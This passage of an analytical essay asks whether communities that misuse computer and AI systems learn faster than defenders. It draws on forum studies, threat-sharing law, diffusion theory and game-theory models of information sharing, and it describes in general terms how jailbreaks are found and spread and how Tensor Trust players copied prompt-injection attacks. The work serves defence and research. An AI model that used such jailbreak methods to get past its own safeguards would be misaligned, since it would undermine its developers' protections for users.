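# Why misuse communities may learn faster than defenders, and which institutions could close the gap

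## The two communities and what it means to learn faster

People who misuse computer and AI systems trade methods on forums, markets and chat channels, while the people who defend those systems trade warnings through sharing centres, company agreements and published reports. Security professionals often say that attackers copy one another within days while defenders wait for legal approval. The comparison matters more now that some attacks on AI systems are just a paragraph of text that any reader can paste and send.

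Troels Oerting, a Danish investigator with 35 years of police experience, gave a typical version of this view when he said that online crime groups "are sharing much better than we are at the moment". A SecurityWeek columnist attributed the difference to motive, arguing that criminals share because it makes them money sooner, while nobody on a security team ever got into trouble for keeping information too secret.

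Richard Bejtlich, a security writer, disputed Oerting's remark in TaoSecurity's *Five Ways That Good Guys Share More Than Bad Guys* (2016). He complained that people make such statements without evidence, and he listed what defenders share with one another: vendors' reports, government warnings (FBI agents told more than 3,000 US companies in 2013 that hackers had got into their systems), books, conferences and private exchange groups. He asked where the underground's books were. His point is fair, but it concerns how much each side shares. A reader replied under the post that attackers may not need to share much, because a single tip about a good way into a system can help them a lot. Neither Oerting nor Bejtlich measured how long information took to spread.

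Some reporting supports the claim that lawyers slow defenders' sharing of threat information. A 2015 US law that shields companies from liability when they share such information lapsed in autumn 2025. *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (Axios, 2025) reported that companies that had kept their legal teams only generally informed then began to involve them more in deciding what to share. A year later, the head of the FBI's cyber division still saw firms hesitating to call the bureau, and the FBI was holding summits for companies' outside counsel, according to *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information* (Starks, 2026). But *Companies still sharing US cyberthreat intel despite lapse of liability law* (Hughes, 2025) found that companies carried on sharing, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) concluded that sharing slowed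 without collapsing. None of these accounts estimates how much time legal involvement adds.

So the popular claim combines at least four statements: that attackers share more than defenders do, that a new method reaches many attackers within days of getting out, that legal review is what holds defenders back, and that the delay leaves systems vulnerable that faster sharing would have protected. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

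### Who is in a misuse community

A misuse community is a set of people who exchange methods for using computer or AI systems to do harm. *The Art of Cybercrime Community Research* (Hughes, Pastrana and colleagues, 2024) surveys 99 studies of such communities. A typical forum has boards for different topics, where members start threads with a question or an idea and others reply. Some forums also let members award one another reputation points, a rough guide to whom to trust. A marketplace resembles an online shop, with prices, seller ratings and customer feedback. Chat channels on services such as Telegram and Discord have much less structure. Plenty of the conversation in these communities has nothing to do with crime.

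*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) uses data from forums that range from HackForums, an open site for beginners, to Exploit.in, XSS and RAMP, which admit people only by invitation or after vetting. The data supplier, the security firm Flare Systems, was collecting about 150,000 posts a day from 170 forums and 29 marketplaces in November 2025, along with more than 240 million messages from over 87,000 Telegram channels. Entry rules that keep police and researchers out of the closed forums also keep out most of the people who might have learned something from them.

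Many members of misuse communities never learn much because they can buy or rent ready-made criminal tools and support that require little skill to use. This practice is called cybercrime-as-a-service, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has described an extensive online trade in it, as SecurityWeek noted. The trade can spread the ability to attack much further than the understanding of how the attacks work.

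Communities that misuse AI models commonly share jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developer built safeguards to prevent. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) cites a count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Other groups form around a particular abuse. In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) studied 4chan and Reddit boards whose members use AI to make sexual images of real people without their consent. They sorted the posts by role: educators share tools and answer requests for them, requesters ask for help, promoters advertise commercial products, and veterans discuss the community itself. The roles describe posts rather than people because most 4chan users are anonymous, so one person may fill several. Teaching seems to matter, since Medeiros and colleagues linked educators to 56.3% of the cases in which a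 newcomer became a creator.

### Who the defenders are

Most defence happens inside companies, where security teams read logs, investigate break-ins and repair what failed. AI companies, meaning developers of leading models such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also watch for customers who misuse their models. These teams can share two main kinds of information with outsiders. An indicator is a technical trace of an attack that a machine can check for, such as the internet address of a criminal's server, the fingerprint of a malicious file or the subject line of a fraudulent email. Threat intelligence is information about attackers, their tools and their methods that somebody has analysed and put into context to help others decide what to do. Both definitions follow NIST, the US standards agency, in its *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016). The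 aim of sharing, in a phrase the guide borrows, is for "one organization's detection to become another's prevention".

Defenders share threat intelligence through several kinds of institution. An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, is a membership body for a single sector, such as health care. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation*, the Clinton administration called for these centres in the 1990s, but many companies remained reluctant to discuss their weaknesses, often for legal reasons. The National Council of ISACs, which dates from 2003, now has 28 member organisations. Public agencies such as the FBI warn victims and issue alerts. Security firms also run exchanges among themselves. In *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, Jeremy Brown (2026) wrote that his firm, Trinity Cyber, gives the Cyber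 Threat Alliance several thousand indicators a week, and he acknowledged that using another team's findings takes work.

Even a perfect liability shield would leave many obstacles to sharing warnings. Johnson and colleagues list legal teams that restrict what can be shared, but they also list many other problems. Partners have to build trust before an incident. Recipients have to check that a warning is correct and relevant, and too many warnings can overwhelm the staff who handle them. Government material may be classified. A company that contributes anonymously risks less embarrassment, but recipients then have less reason to believe the warning.

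### Four stages of learning

Researchers who study organisations usually divide "learning" into several activities. *Knowing How Terrorist Groups Learn and Adapt Can Aid Counterterrorism Efforts* (2005), from the US research institute RAND, describes how Brian Jackson and his colleagues divided terrorist groups' learning into acquiring, interpreting, distributing and storing knowledge. A group has to store knowledge to keep its abilities when it loses members. A similar division suits both misuse communities and defenders.

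| Stage | Misuse community | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a method | A forum member rewords a request until a chatbot stops refusing it. | An analyst at the AI company notices odd requests in the logs and works out the trick. |
| Spreading it | The member posts the wording in a thread. | The analyst sends a description to other AI companies. |
| Putting it to use | A reader pastes the wording and gets a fraudulent letter. | A second company changes its filter, and the wording stops working there. |
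| Keeping it when people leave | Someone saves the wording in a guide that outlasts its author's account. | The company adds the attack to the tests that every later model must pass. |

A lead at one stage does not imply a lead at the others. A thread might spread a jailbreak to a thousand readers by evening, but the method becomes useless if the AI company blocks it overnight. Similarly, an ISAC might deliver an indicator to every member in seconds, but the members' own teams might take three weeks to load it. Attackers also need less success, since one method that works on one poorly maintained system can be enough for them, while defenders have to fix every system that the method threatens.

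A misuse community can be bad at inventing methods and still be very good at copying them. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) measured jailbreak attempts in large collections of conversations with language models. The attempts were no more complex than ordinary chat, even in communities that exist for jailbreaking, and harmful replies became rarer over time. The paper interprets this as defenders pulling ahead. That may be right about finding methods, but complexity is a poor guide to harm because a crude method can still work. The paper also warns that if academics publish a truly new attack, it could spread rapidly.

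The same attack text can help one player copy an attack and another repair a defence. In the online game Tensor Trust, each player guarded a virtual bank account with written instructions to a language model and tried to talk other players' models into granting access. Each account's history showed the full text of every attack on it, so that the owner could repair the defence. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed all 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Of the attacks that had beaten them, players used 10.0% against someone else within a week. They did the same with 0.03% of comparable attacks that were circulating at the same time but had never reached them. When owners returned within a week of a breach, they changed their defence in 78% of cases, and attacks of the same family then succeeded 24.5 percentage points less often, relative to other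 defenders.

Those two rates have different bases, so they do not show which response was more common. It is clearer that copied attacks had a wider reach, because they went on to threaten other accounts while a repair protected only one. But this was a game whose rules rewarded attacking, and players could make fixes without legal approval.

### How new methods spread

Diffusion is the spread of something new through a population over time. The American sociologist Everett Rogers popularised the theory in a 1962 book, and Dupont and colleagues have applied it to cybercrime. The share of people who have adopted something new, plotted against time, usually forms a stretched S. The curve is nearly flat while a few enthusiasts experiment, steep once others copy them, and flat again when few people are left to adopt it. Rogers divided the population by adoption date into innovators (2.5%), early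 adopters (13.5%), an early majority (34%), a late majority (34%) and laggards (16%). These percentages come from cutting a bell curve at one and two standard deviations from the average adoption date, so they are a convention and real cases will differ.

The curve shows that "faster" can mean several things. One group's curve can start earlier than another's, climb more steeply, or level off higher. A jailbreak that fifty people use in an afternoon and abandon within days has a steep curve with a very low ceiling. A security update might take months to spread but reach nearly every machine.

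Rogers also named five attributes of an innovation and said that how potential adopters perceive them affects the speed of adoption. Relative advantage is the gain over what people already do. Compatibility is the fit with their needs and values. Complexity, which slows adoption, is how hard the innovation is to understand and use. Trialability is the chance to experiment before committing, and observability is how easily other people can see the results.

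A working jailbreak scores well on nearly all of these. It takes a minute to try and no skill to use, and the result appears on the screen. Tensor Trust players also paid attention to results and copied the attacks that succeeded. Some attacks drew a reply that began with "access granted" but did not count as a success under the rules, and Chen and colleagues found that players reused these about as rarely as plain failures. A defender's new filter scores much worse on the same measures. Engineers have to test it against ordinary customers' traffic before they switch it on, and when it works, nobody sees the attack it prevented. Simple indicators are an exception, since a machine can load a list of bad addresses with little human effort, although an attacker can change address just as easily.

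Not every criminal method spreads like a jailbreak. People tend to pass on news after hearing it once, but they often adopt a risky new method only after several people they trust have done so, and trust is scarce among criminals. Dupont and colleagues argue that the theory needs extra variables, or "change retardants", for such settings: rumours, fear of arrest and well-known failures.

### Where the evidence is blind

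Six kinds of evidence bear on the claim, and each has a different weakness. Economic models can show who has a reason to share information, but the results depend on the motives the modeller assumes. Forum records show people teaching one another, but skilled members may keep their best methods to themselves, and some posters are undercover analysts building a cover story. The forum research is also narrow, since 96% of the studies that Hughes and colleagues reviewed looked at English-language forums, often the same few.

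Timing data compare the date of a known flaw with the dates of its first use and its repair. Undetected attacks have no date, so the earliest uses are the most likely to be missing. AI companies' reports on misuse draw on logs that outsiders cannot see, and the companies choose what to publish. Firms that sell security have a further reason to make threats look large. Dupont and colleagues cite a report from MIT's Sloan School of Management that described 80% of ransomware as AI-enabled, a figure that experienced security professionals quickly discredited.

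Audits of sharing centres are the most systematic evidence on the defenders' side, but they mostly count messages. By that measure, a centre that sends a million indicators and stops nothing ranks above one that sends a single indicator that saves a hospital. Case reports come closer to measuring outcomes, but people tend to write up the exchanges that went very well or very badly.

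## Economic models of who shares what they know

A member of a misuse community who posts a working jailbreak usually gets something for it. On forums with reputation points, a high score helps a member sell things later. Someone with a tool to sell can give away a simple version to attract customers. Sometimes the tool secretly steals for the person who shared it. Herley and Florêncio's *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* describes phishing kits, ready-made fake login pages, whose hidden code sent every stolen password to the kit's author as well as to the criminal running it.

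An AI company that spots a new jailbreak in its logs and blocks it has already had nearly all the benefit it will ever get from the discovery. Writing a warning takes an analyst's time and perhaps a lawyer's, and the benefit goes to other companies, some of them competitors. Any number of companies can use the warning without using it up, and it is hard to stop it from spreading. Economists call such things public goods and expect people to supply too few of them, because everyone would rather someone else supplied them. Free riding means benefiting from what others share while sharing nothing oneself.

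### When competitors have a reason to share

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. More spending makes a breach less likely, with diminishing returns. Each firm shares anywhere from none to all of what it learns, and sharing makes its partner safer. Each firm tries to minimise the sum of its expected breach losses and its security spending. Neither firm gains customers when the other is breached, so the model leaves out one obvious reason not to share.

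Suppose an outside body can set the amount of sharing and enforce it at no cost. In the simplest version of the model, a partner's shared spending directly replaces some of a firm's own. If two identical firms would each spend 10 alone and must share half of what they learn, each now spends 6.67, because 6.67 plus half of 6.67 is 10. They are as safe as before, for a third less money. In the general version, security can go up or down. In one numerical example, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 once it receives shared information, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. Enforced sharing still always leaves both firms better off, because their total costs fall. But each firm ignores how its spending benefits the other, so at least one of them spends less than would be best for the pair.

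The result changes when the firms choose for themselves how much to share. Sharing is free in this model and causes no embarrassment, but it still hurts the firm that does it, because its partner responds by cutting its own security spending and then has less to send back. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only equilibrium, where neither firm can do better by changing its own choice, is no sharing at all. Their formula supports a slightly weaker conclusion. A firm whose partner shares nothing has no return flow to lose, so it does equally well whether or not it shares. It would choose not to share if writing a warning took even a little money or effort.

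The little data Gordon and colleagues had fits this. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified an ISAC, though many other things could explain those answers, including fear of bad publicity. Gordon and colleagues also worked out a remedy. The sharing body charges each member for the losses other members suffer and pays it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone behaved ideally. A firm then bears the full cost of withholding information. But the body would need to know every member's potential losses and how each member's spending affects its risk of a breach, which no real ISAC could know.

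Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a much more optimistic result by adding customers to the model. Two firms sell competing but somewhat different products. They choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set prices. A firm's sales rise when it spends more on security and fall when its rival does, because the rival now looks safer. Sales also rise when the rival shares information, since customers trust a firm that learns from others. But a firm that shares risks having news of its own breaches leak. This risk was real. In January 2003, the software security firm NGSS accused CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, of passing its vulnerability reports to third parties, and it later cut ties with the centre.

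In this model, sharing can be profitable because it raises prices. When a firm shares, its rival's product becomes more attractive, so the rival raises its price, and the first firm can then charge more without losing customers. This effect matters most when the products are close substitutes, because price competition is most intense then. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore find that tougher competition leads to more sharing. They also find that larger firms share more than small ones, and that when one firm shares more, the other responds by sharing more and spending more on security.

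Much of this depends on the assumptions. If shared information put customers off instead of reassuring them, neither firm would share anything. If it cut the rival's cost on every unit sold, the rival could lower its prices, which weakens the motive to share and can bring back free riding. The firms never share everything, because Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the cost of leaks outweighs the gains by that point. Even in the favourable case, the firms share less than would maximise their joint profits, and the amount best for society is higher still. Part of the firms' gain comes from charging customers higher prices.

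The more pessimistic of the two models is the better starting point for AI companies. Most people who use a chatbot don't know whether its developer shares jailbreak warnings with competitors, so sharing probably does little to reassure customers, apart from the large businesses and governments that ask about security. Without that reassurance, the firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model stop sharing too. However, the pessimistic model assumes that firms decide only once how much to share, while AI companies deal with one another year after year.

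### A sharing game with six firms

Repeated dealings can change whether firms share what they know. In a small game that illustrates this, six firms each find one warning per round. A firm that shares its warning loses 5, and each of the other five gains 3, so every shared warning gives the others 15 in total.

In a single round, no firm shares, because a firm that shares pays 5 and gets nothing back, whatever the others do. All six end up with 0. If all six had shared, each would have received five warnings worth 15 in total, paid 5, and ended up with 10.

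Now let the game go on indefinitely, and let the group expel for good any firm that stops sharing. The result depends on how much firms care about the future. The discount factor, written δ, is the value today of a gain of 1 in the next round: a firm with δ = 0.9 counts next round's 10 as worth 9 now. The steps are short:

- A firm that keeps sharing gets 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ).
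- A firm that stops gets the others' warnings for one last round without paying, which is worth 15, and then 0 forever.
- Sharing therefore holds when 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15. That means 1 − δ ≤ 2/3, or δ ≥ 1/3.

The threshold is the cost of sharing divided by the value of what a firm receives, here 5/15. In a group of three firms it would be 5/6, and two firms would never share, since each would give up 5 to receive 3. A larger group therefore sustains sharing more easily, provided that everyone can see who is contributing.

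A threshold of 1/3 is very low. If a round lasts a month, any firm that expects to be in business next year meets it easily, so impatience is unlikely to be what stops companies from sharing. Detection is a much bigger problem, because a firm that sends no warnings may be free riding or may have found nothing. If the others need k rounds to tell the difference, the free rider collects 15 in each of those rounds, and sharing holds only when δ^k is at least 1/3. With four rounds, δ must be at least 0.76. With twelve, it must be at least 0.91. If nobody can ever tell, the firms have the same incentives as in the single-round game. A firm could also stay in the group by sending worthless warnings, which an expulsion rule that counts messages would miss.

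Even with perfect detection, the threat of exclusion has to be believable. The remaining members might want to readmit a firm whose warnings they need, and a firm that expects to be readmitted has less to fear. Repetition doesn't guarantee sharing either, because if six firms never share and don't expect each other to, none has a reason to start. A forum member avoids these problems because the reward for a good post comes soon after it.

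### Racing a method with a warning

Motives determine whether people share what they know, but the popular claim is about how fast misuse communities learn compared with defenders. The growth rates in the following example are invented to show how the arithmetic works.

Logistic growth is a simple mathematical version of Rogers's S-shaped adoption curve. The share of people using a method grows each day by a rate r times the share who already use it times the share who do not. The odds of adoption (users divided by non-users) therefore grow exponentially at rate r. Going from 1% to 50% adoption raises the odds 99-fold, from 1/99 to 1, which takes ln(99)/r days, or about 4.6/r.

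Suppose a jailbreak spreads through a misuse community at r = 0.5. A warning about it spreads among defenders at r = 0.2, but only after the company that found the jailbreak spends 14 days getting approval to share.

| Case | Approval (days) | Spread from 1% to 50% (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse community, r = 0.5 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Defenders, r = 0.2 | 14 | 23 | 37 |
| Defenders, approval time halved | 7 | 23 | 30 |
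| Defenders, rate doubled to 0.4 | 14 | 11.5 | 25.5 |
| Defenders, both changes | 7 | 11.5 | 18.5 |
| Defenders, no approval needed | 0 | 23 | 23 |

The jailbreak has reached about 92% of the misuse community by day 14, when the defenders' lawyers sign off. Doubling the rate at which information then spreads among defenders would save 11.5 days, while halving the approval time, the usual focus of complaints about slow defenders, would save only 7. Doubling the rate saves more as long as approval takes less time than the spread, which here takes 23 days. If approval took 30 days, halving it would save 15 days, so it would be the better choice.

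Neither change alone would let the defenders catch up. Approval takes 14 days, which is already longer than the jailbreak's 9, so no rate of spread could make up for it. Removing approval entirely would still leave the defenders two weeks behind. To catch up, they would need both instant approval and a rate of spread as high as the attackers'.

The example also assumes that approval happens once, at the start. If each company that receives the warning runs its own legal review before acting on it, the delay recurs at every step and lowers r. Legal reform would then help more than the table shows, and so would a standard format that lets engineers load a warning straight into a filter.

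### One open door

Reaching half of the defenders is a lenient standard, since an attacker needs only one AI company that has not blocked the method. Suppose that ten companies each independently block a given method with probability 0.9. The chance that all ten block it is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one does not.

If all ten companies raised their blocking probability to 0.99, the chance of at least one failing to block would drop to just under 10%. Getting it below 5% would take a blocking probability of about 0.995 at each company. If only seven share warnings and reach 0.99 while the other three stay at 0.9, the chance is 32%, more than three times what it would be if all ten had joined. A model that anyone can download and modify is worse still, because its developer can no longer block anything.

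Real failures are unlikely to be independent, because companies that use similar training methods and filters will tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, where all ten succeed or fail together, the chance of at least one failure drops to 10%, but any failure would involve all ten. The calculation also treats all failures as equally serious, though a weak model that answers a dangerous question badly may be of little use to an attacker.

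### Cheating in criminal markets

The models so far assume that members of the misuse community share willingly and believe what they read. Herley and Florêncio, both at Microsoft Research, argued in the late 2000s that criminal markets work much less well than this. They looked at studies of public chat channels where people advertised stolen card numbers, phishing kits and other criminal goods and services. They were puzzled that sellers offered card numbers for between 50 cents and $12, even when thousands of dollars were available on the card.

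Herley and Florêncio argue that the chat channels where criminals trade stolen card numbers are a market for lemons, a term from the economist George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will offer only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars then keep them, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less. In the chat channels, a seller could hand over an invalid number, sell the same number to twenty people, or take the money and vanish. Criminals called such cheats "rippers", and a ripper whose name became known could pick a new one. In one study that Herley and Florêncio cite, 22% of the card numbers posted on a channel failed a basic arithmetic check that every real card number passes.

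One economic model treats cheating in the market for stolen card numbers as a tax on every deal and estimates its size. Suppose that a genuine number yields $35 of fraud on average, after the banks have blocked most attempts, and that numbers sell for $3.50. A buyer who wants to double his money needs $7 back for each number he buys, and gets it if one number in five is genuine. So the price is consistent with 80% of the numbers on offer coming from rippers, the sellers who cheat their buyers. Of the $3,500 that buyers pay for a thousand numbers, honest sellers receive $700 and rippers $2,800. This estimate is very sensitive to the price. At $12 a number, the share from rippers falls to about 31%, and at 50 cents it rises to 97%.

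Criminals can avoid the tax by dealing repeatedly with partners who have proved reliable. Herley and Florêncio therefore expect two tiers. Organised gangs in the upper tier extract the full value of what they steal without advertising it. The lower tier trades in public channels and consists of newcomers, people without connections and the rippers who prey on them. The goods on sale there are easy to get but hard to turn into money. If that is right, records of public channels mostly show the less able criminals. Herley and Florêncio also point out that none of the studies they reviewed confirmed a completed sale of illicit goods.

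The main condition for a market for lemons is missing for free jailbreaks, because a reader can test one in a minute. Paid tools are closer to the card numbers, because the buyer has to trust the seller about what is inside. The argument about withholding probably applies more strongly to jailbreaks. Someone who earns money from a jailbreak has a good reason to keep it private, since the AI company can also learn from a public post what to block. Misuse communities may therefore share second-rate methods very quickly while hardly sharing their best ones.

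That would reassure defenders only a little, because Herley and Florêncio think that the lower tier, although it earns little, probably causes most of the indirect costs of cybercrime, such as spam filtering and the loss of trust in email. A phisher who gets one password from a million emails annoys nearly as many people as one who gets a hundred passwords from the same number. Their argument also rests on economic reasoning about chat channels with weak reputation systems, and forums with stricter rules on trust may have much less cheating.

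### Small groups against bureaucracies

Withholding and cheating are problems between criminals who barely know one another, but they may be less of a problem inside a close-knit group. Kenney (1999), in *When Criminals Out-Smart the State*, argued that Colombian drug-trafficking organisations changed their practices based on experience, stored the lessons in routines and kept the innovations that worked. He used this to help explain why the trade survived after the government dismantled the Medellín and Cali groups.

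He widened the argument in a 2007 book, *From Pablo to Osama*, which compares traffickers and terrorist networks with the agencies that pursue them and draws on interviews with former traffickers. Its central idea is "competitive adaptation", in which each side learns from what the other does, so neither side's learning can be understood on its own. Romero Cevallos (2010), in a review of the book, describes each side's advantages. Traffickers choose when and how to act, so they need less information than the people trying to stop them. Their organisations are small and have few layers, so they can make decisions quickly, while agencies have to follow laws and procedures. But the agencies have force and money, and they can collect and circulate information much more easily. Traffickers have to keep their cells apart for safety, which prevents the cells from learning from one another.

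In *Assessing the Dangers of Illicit Networks* (2008), Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones accept that theorists have good reasons to expect networks to learn fast, since members can try out an idea without waiting for permission, but they doubt that those reasons hold for groups in hiding. They cite Kenney's own finding that cells often learn only from their direct experience. Written records are dangerous to keep, so much of the group's memory is in people's heads. Over two years, police in Montreal repeatedly seized one drug network's shipments but left the network running so that they could gather evidence. The traffickers blamed one another and took bigger risks to make up their losses, instead of working out how to avoid the next seizure. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Jones picked famous networks instead of a representative sample, so their cases show that secrecy can badly impair learning but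 not how often it does.

Secrecy also makes practice harder. Kenney spent five months interviewing militants and officials in Britain and Spain, and reported the results in the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (2010). He distinguishes technical knowledge, which people can write down and pass on, from practical skill, which comes only from repeated practice. The doctors behind the failed car bombings in London and Glasgow in 2007 were well educated, but they lacked the bomb-making skills of the petty criminals who had killed 56 people in London two years earlier. Practising puts militants at risk of detection, but without practice they make mistakes that the police can notice.

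A jailbreak consists almost entirely of written knowledge, so much of this difficulty doesn't apply to it. Kenney's limit matters more for attacks that take several steps, or for adapting a jailbreak after the AI company has blocked it. In those cases, the attacker has to experiment, and if the model runs on the company's servers, each failed attempt leaves a record the company can study.

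## Forum records: how criminals teach one another, and what closing a forum does

Researchers have copied millions of posts from forums where criminals teach one another. The posts can show who asks questions, who answers them and what members do when police close a site. They rarely show whether a reader went on to attack anyone.

### Where the records come from

Researchers usually collect posts with a crawler, a program that opens a site's pages one after another and saves the text. The largest collection available to them is CrimeBB, which the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre shares with academics who sign a usage agreement. *Crime VIP* (Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2026) reports that in 2025 CrimeBB still covered only forums that anyone can join, most of them in English.

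They have now added a closed Russian-English forum under the alias XIN. They had a single account, supplied by a company, and expected to lose it if the forum's staff noticed a crawler reading ten-year-old threads at high speed. So the crawler imitated a human visitor, and copying 1.3 million posts took five years. It still missed a board open only to members whom others vouch for, and a few posts hidden from accounts that have not posted enough.

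Security firms scrape on a much larger scale, as Flare did for Dupont and colleagues, but outsiders cannot easily check how a firm chose its forums, and the firm is selling the results. Leaks are a third source. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) checked their own measurements against leaked logs from three websites that sold attacks. One site, vDOS, had logged about 170,000 attacks in under three months of 2016. Such logs show what customers did, which forum posts almost never do.

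Crawlers don't capture private messages or the activity of people who only read. When researchers counted XIN's registered members, there were about 85,000, of whom only about 34,000 had ever posted. A member who copies a method from a thread without posting looks the same in the data as one who never opened it. Forum records therefore probably understate how far methods spread.

### Who asks and who answers

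In *The classification of hackers by knowledge exchange behaviors*, Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2015) studied how the members of one popular forum changed as they kept posting. They downloaded about 750,000 posts written by 47,257 people between February 2007 and August 2010. Research assistants read 10,000 of these and marked each as asking for knowledge, offering it, or neither. The team trained a program on most of the marked posts and had it sort the rest. In tests, it was right 69% to 79% of the time, depending on the kind of post.

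The study then divided each member's history into blocks of five posts, counted the questions and answers in each block, and fitted one straight line to the question counts and another to the answer counts. Each line could rise or fall, which gives four profiles.

| Profile | Questions over time | Answers over time | Members | Average reputation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guru | Fewer | More | 288 | 56.6 |
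| Casual | Fewer | Almost flat | 676 | 20.3 |
| Learning | More | More | 704 | 22.9 |
| Novice | More | Fewer | 385 | 4.9 |

With each new block of five posts, the learning members wrote on average about 0.2 more answers and 0.4 more questions than in the block before, so they began to teach while still asking questions. Their early posts earned them less reputation than casual members had, but they later overtook them. A plausible explanation is that someone who has just solved a problem can help the next person who has it. If so, a forum gains teachers as it gains learners. A company's security team doesn't grow this way, because its customers don't become analysts.

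Zhang and colleagues identified gurus by their increasing number of answers, so the increase is true by definition. The reputation scores are better evidence because other members awarded them. Gurus also wrote more than 14 replies each on the beginners' board, compared with fewer than five for novices.

The profiles also cover only 4% of the people who posted. Zhang and colleagues dropped the 36,184 who wrote fewer than ten posts and about 9,000 more whose behaviour showed no clear trend. Most visitors to a forum seem to ask something once or twice and leave.

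The mix of profiles depends heavily on the method. *Dissecting the Learning Behaviors in Hacker Forums*, an earlier paper by Tsang, Zhang and colleagues in the same group, looked only at the posts that open threads. Of 318 heavy posters with clear trends, 145 asked less and answered more over time, which is the guru pattern. Only six did more of both, so the learning profile covers 2% of members in this paper, compared with a third in the later one. Both papers suggest that some people who arrive with questions later supply answers. Neither tested whether members could do anything new afterwards, and some of them were probably security professionals. The link that Medeiros and colleagues found between educators and newcomers' first AI-made images comes closer to showing that teaching works.

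### Closed forums and separate languages

Private forums have a reputation for teaching crime better than public ones. Flare's *Private forums increase transmission of knowledge by malicious actors* (2021) compared the teaching sections of one public and one private forum, using a four-step model of group learning in which somebody raises a problem, others explore it, the group combines their ideas, and the group settles on a solution. On the public forum, 8% of threads reached the last step, compared with 37% on the private one.

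The time that threads took to reach a solution matters more for the claim that attackers learn fast. Solved threads took 196 days on average on the public forum and 60 days on the private one. A few revived old threads could have inflated these averages, but the averages don't suggest a community where knowledge spreads within days. Unlike a jailbreak, which fits into a single post, a question about how to break into a particular kind of system needs somebody who knows the answer and is willing to give it.

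Flare sells access to closed forums, so it had a reason to find them valuable. It concluded that private forums spread mentoring among more people, but it based this on a misreading of the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. It took a score near 1 to mean that everyone shares the teaching, when such a score normally means that a few people do nearly all of it. Its scores, read in the usual way, suggest that the private forum depended more on a few mentors.

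Private forums can also be large. *Private Clubs For Hackers* (Décary-Hétu, Brunoni and colleagues, 2022) compared a private forum of more than 60,000 members with a public one of more than 185,000. The private forum had over a million posts, or roughly 17 per member, and the public one had about 345,000, or roughly two per member. Over about eight months, the researchers found 136 offers of malicious software on the private forum and 86 on the public one. That difference is real, but too small to suggest that the private forum was reserved for an elite.

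Language can divide a forum's members even after they have all gained access. Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues (2026) studied an earlier copy of XIN, with 18 years of posts, in *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums*. They translated the Russian text into English, used a program to group paragraphs with similar meanings, and compared the keywords of the Russian and English groups. Of 1,667 Russian topics, 306 had no counterpart in English, and 127 of the 658 English topics had none in Russian. At most 30% of the members who posted wrote in both languages.

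Some of these pockets were only lists of television series or bands, but others held criminal know-how. A Russian thread gave detailed instructions for bypassing the password on a computer's start-up settings, while the only English conversation on the subject was a request for help. Russian speakers also had advice on deleting logs that police could use as evidence and on staying calm under interrogation.

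This is good evidence that knowledge can fail to spread across a forum, but weaker evidence that anyone lacked the knowledge altogether, because a member who reads only English can find instructions for resetting such a password elsewhere. The analysis used only thread titles and opening posts, so it would have missed an English answer in the replies to a thread about something else. The researchers themselves got past the language barrier with Google Translate, which forum members can also use.

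### Renting the skill

The best-documented case of cybercrime-as-a-service is the market for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks for about $10 to $20 a month, and the buyer needs little more than the victim's internet address and a way to pay.

In the most common type of attack, the booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. The customer sees none of this. One British teenager ran a booter called Titaniumstresser and personally launched 594 attacks, while the service as a whole reportedly carried out 1.7 million. Nearly all of them therefore came from customers, who didn't need to understand how the system worked.

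Booter customers often fail to take basic precautions. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, logged visits to booter sites after police had seized them. Only about 2% of the visits came through a public proxy, which would have hidden the visitor's address, and none came through Tor, an anonymity network. Some smaller booters also rent attack capacity by passing their customers' orders to a larger service, and ten suppliers accounted for 97% of this traffic to the seized sites.

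The XIN archive shows the shift from learning skills to buying them. A board for miscellaneous topics was the busiest until 2013, and the boards on malware and hacking were among the top five in 2010. In 2025 the most active board was for auctions, and the third most active was for arbitration, where the forum settles disputes over deals. Mischinger and colleagues see the arbitration board as an effort to keep out the cheating that ruins criminal markets. They also found that posts fell after 2017 while new threads held steady, so conversations became shorter.

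In a rental market, only a website's address has to spread, so thousands of customers can arrive quickly. But they all depend on a few suppliers, whom police can find.

### Reusing other people's work

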